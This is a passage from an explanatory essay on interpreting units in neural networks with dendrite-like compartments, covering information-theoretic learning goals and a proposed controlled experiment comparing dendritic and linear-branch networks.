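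In Iyer and colleagues' unit, context scales the whole sum w · x by σ(d), which is never negative. Context can therefore weaken the unit's response but can't reverse it or change the pattern the unit detects. A label for that pattern still applies and needs only a note of the tasks in which the unit is active. The face-or-voice cell described earlier, by contrast, could switch features because its context inputs acted on separate branches.

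The note isn't enough when the digits are scrambled, because each task rearranges the pixels differently. A set of weights that matches a vertical stroke in one task matches scattered bits of ink in another. A unit active in both tasks responds to the same pattern of pixels, but that pattern corresponds to a different part of a digit in each task.

An output of zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the pattern is absent, that the dendrites have reduced the unit's activity, or that other units responded more strongly. A researcher can often distinguish these cases by reading d as well as y. After training, most segments responded weakly to most contexts and strongly to a few, so a segment may well be easier to label than the unit it controls.

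### Learning goals stated in bits

Most attempts to read a unit start after training. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for interpretable neural learning*, instead specify beforehand what kind of information each unit should carry. Their units have two compartments, modelled on the basal and apical dendrites of a pyramidal cell. One computes a weighted sum R of the input to be processed, and the other a weighted sum C of the context. The unit's output Y is either +1 or −1, and in two of their three tasks the probability of +1 is

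P(Y = 1) = σ( R · (0.5 + σ(2RC)) )

When R is 2, this probability is 0.95 if C is 1, 0.88 if C is 0 and 0.74 if C is −1. R largely determines the response, and the context adjusts it.

The goal function comes from partial information decomposition, a way of dividing up the information in an output according to where it came from. Some of it may be unique to R, meaning that C could not have supplied it. Some may be unique to C. Redundant information is available from either source alone. Synergistic information requires both together, as when Y is the exclusive-or of two independent inputs. The rest is noise from the unit itself. Each unit adjusts its weights to increase

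G = γ₁ · unique(R) + γ₂ · unique(C) + γ₃ · redundant + γ₄ · synergistic + γ₅ · noise

The designer chooses the five coefficients. Each unit can calculate G from its own inputs and output, so no error signal travels back through the network.

In the first task, ten units learned to recognize handwritten digits. R came from the image, and C indicated during training whether the image showed the unit's assigned digit. The goal was mainly redundant information (γ₃ = 1), with small weights of 0.1 on the unique and synergistic parts to keep units from becoming inactive. A unit that meets this goal outputs the information shared by the image and the label. The network classified 89.7 percent of new images correctly, slightly below the 91.9 percent of logistic regression, a standard linear method.

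In the second task, eight units with no preassigned features received images of 8 × 8 pixels, in which each of eight horizontal bars appeared half the time, independently of the others. Each unit's context was the output of the other seven, and it was rewarded only for information unique to R. Almost every unit came to represent a different bar. Ordinary training can lead one unit to represent two features by accident, but here a unit got no reward for representing what the others already represented.

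In a third task, 100 units stored 35 patterns and could complete them from memory, while a classical Hopfield network of the same size stores 14. The goal was again mostly redundant information, this time between an external pattern and the activity of the other units.

A goal of this kind makes a unit easier to interpret because it describes the unit's role, and because researchers can measure the terms of G to check whether the unit fulfils it. In the rare cases when two units represented the same bar, their unique information was low and their redundant information high. Units for easily confused digits carried more information that was unique to the image, which suggests that their outputs reflected something besides the assigned digit that a label such as "seven" would leave out.

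However, the goal of carrying unique information about the image applies equally to all eight bars, so it doesn't specify which bar a unit should detect. The researchers identified each unit's bar by looking at its weights. Counting bits doesn't guarantee a simple feature either, because the exclusive-or of two bars would also carry one bit about the image. A weighted sum of pixels can't compute an exclusive-or, so the units' simple arithmetic helped keep their outputs readable. Units with powerful nonlinear branches might satisfy the same goal with features that are much harder to describe.

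The amounts also depend on how redundancy is defined. Ordinary information theory supplies only three equations for the four kinds of information, so researchers have to add a measure of redundancy, and they have proposed many that are partly incompatible with one another.

These units are modest evidence about complex dendrites, because both compartments only add up their inputs. When the label is missing at test time, C is 0 and the formula reduces to σ(R), which is a standard unit. Makkeh and colleagues used small networks with a single layer and call them a first step. In *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024), Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues gave each unit a third kind of input, from other units in its layer. Each unit's goal could then be to encode information that the image shares with the label and that its neighbours don't already provide. A network with a hidden layer of these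 units classified handwritten digits about as accurately as one trained with backpropagation. The third input increases the number of terms in the goal function from five to 19, although one term alone captures the goal described above.

### A controlled experiment

No published study seems to have applied unit labelling or sparse autoencoders to a network with dendrites. Safaai and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the image's class from the somas' outputs, but that measures how much the outputs reveal together, not what any one soma represents. Applying either method to such a network would take little compute by the standards of current AI research.

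An experiment should start with artificial images in which shape, colour, texture and position vary independently, and each class is a combination of these features. The researchers would then know the features, and would count a unit that responded to everything red as having one feature, however many classes contained red things. They could separate the possible causes by comparing five networks.

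| Network | Input to each branch | Branch function | Each branch feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendritic | Small patch | Nonlinear | One soma |
| Linear branches | Small patch | Linear | One soma |
| Random wiring | Small patch | Nonlinear | Random somas, with equally many connections in total |
| Full sampling | Whole image | Nonlinear | One soma |
| Plain | Whole image | Nonlinear | Every soma |

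The second network is the most important control. Its point neurons have exactly the same synapses as their dendritic counterparts, so any difference in readability between the two networks would come from the branches' nonlinearity, which is the part of a dendrite that L4 is about.

Matching accuracy is difficult because the linear version will probably do worse. The researchers could enlarge it or stop training the dendritic network early. Each remedy changes something else, so they should try both. *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026) uses plain networks as controls for capacity. Safaai and colleagues matched the numbers of branches, synapses and parameters, and repeated many comparisons with 20 random starts. Both practices would also work for this comparison.

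Measuring readability requires separate scores for branches and somas. One option is to write a label for each element from half of the images, then test on the other half whether the label predicts the element's output at every strength. Another comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), which finds the 80 units most active on average for each concept and measures how much these sets overlap. That score needs a correction for layer size. Two random sets of 80 share about 13 members among 500 somas but only one or two among 5,000 branches, so branches would look more specific even if they weren't.

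The researchers should also replace each branch's output with its average, as Safaai and colleagues did, to test whether the network uses what the label describes. Training a sparse autoencoder at each level would show whether its dictionary features mostly copy single branches or single somas.

If L4 is right, the somas of the dendritic network should be harder to label than those of an equally accurate network with linear branches. If the somas of these two networks are equally easy to label but both differ from those of the full-sampling network, restricted sampling is the more likely cause. If the dendritic network's branches are easy to label but its somas are not, that would mean the somas merge unrelated features, as in the cell that fires for both a face and the smell of coffee, and that it is better to label the branches.
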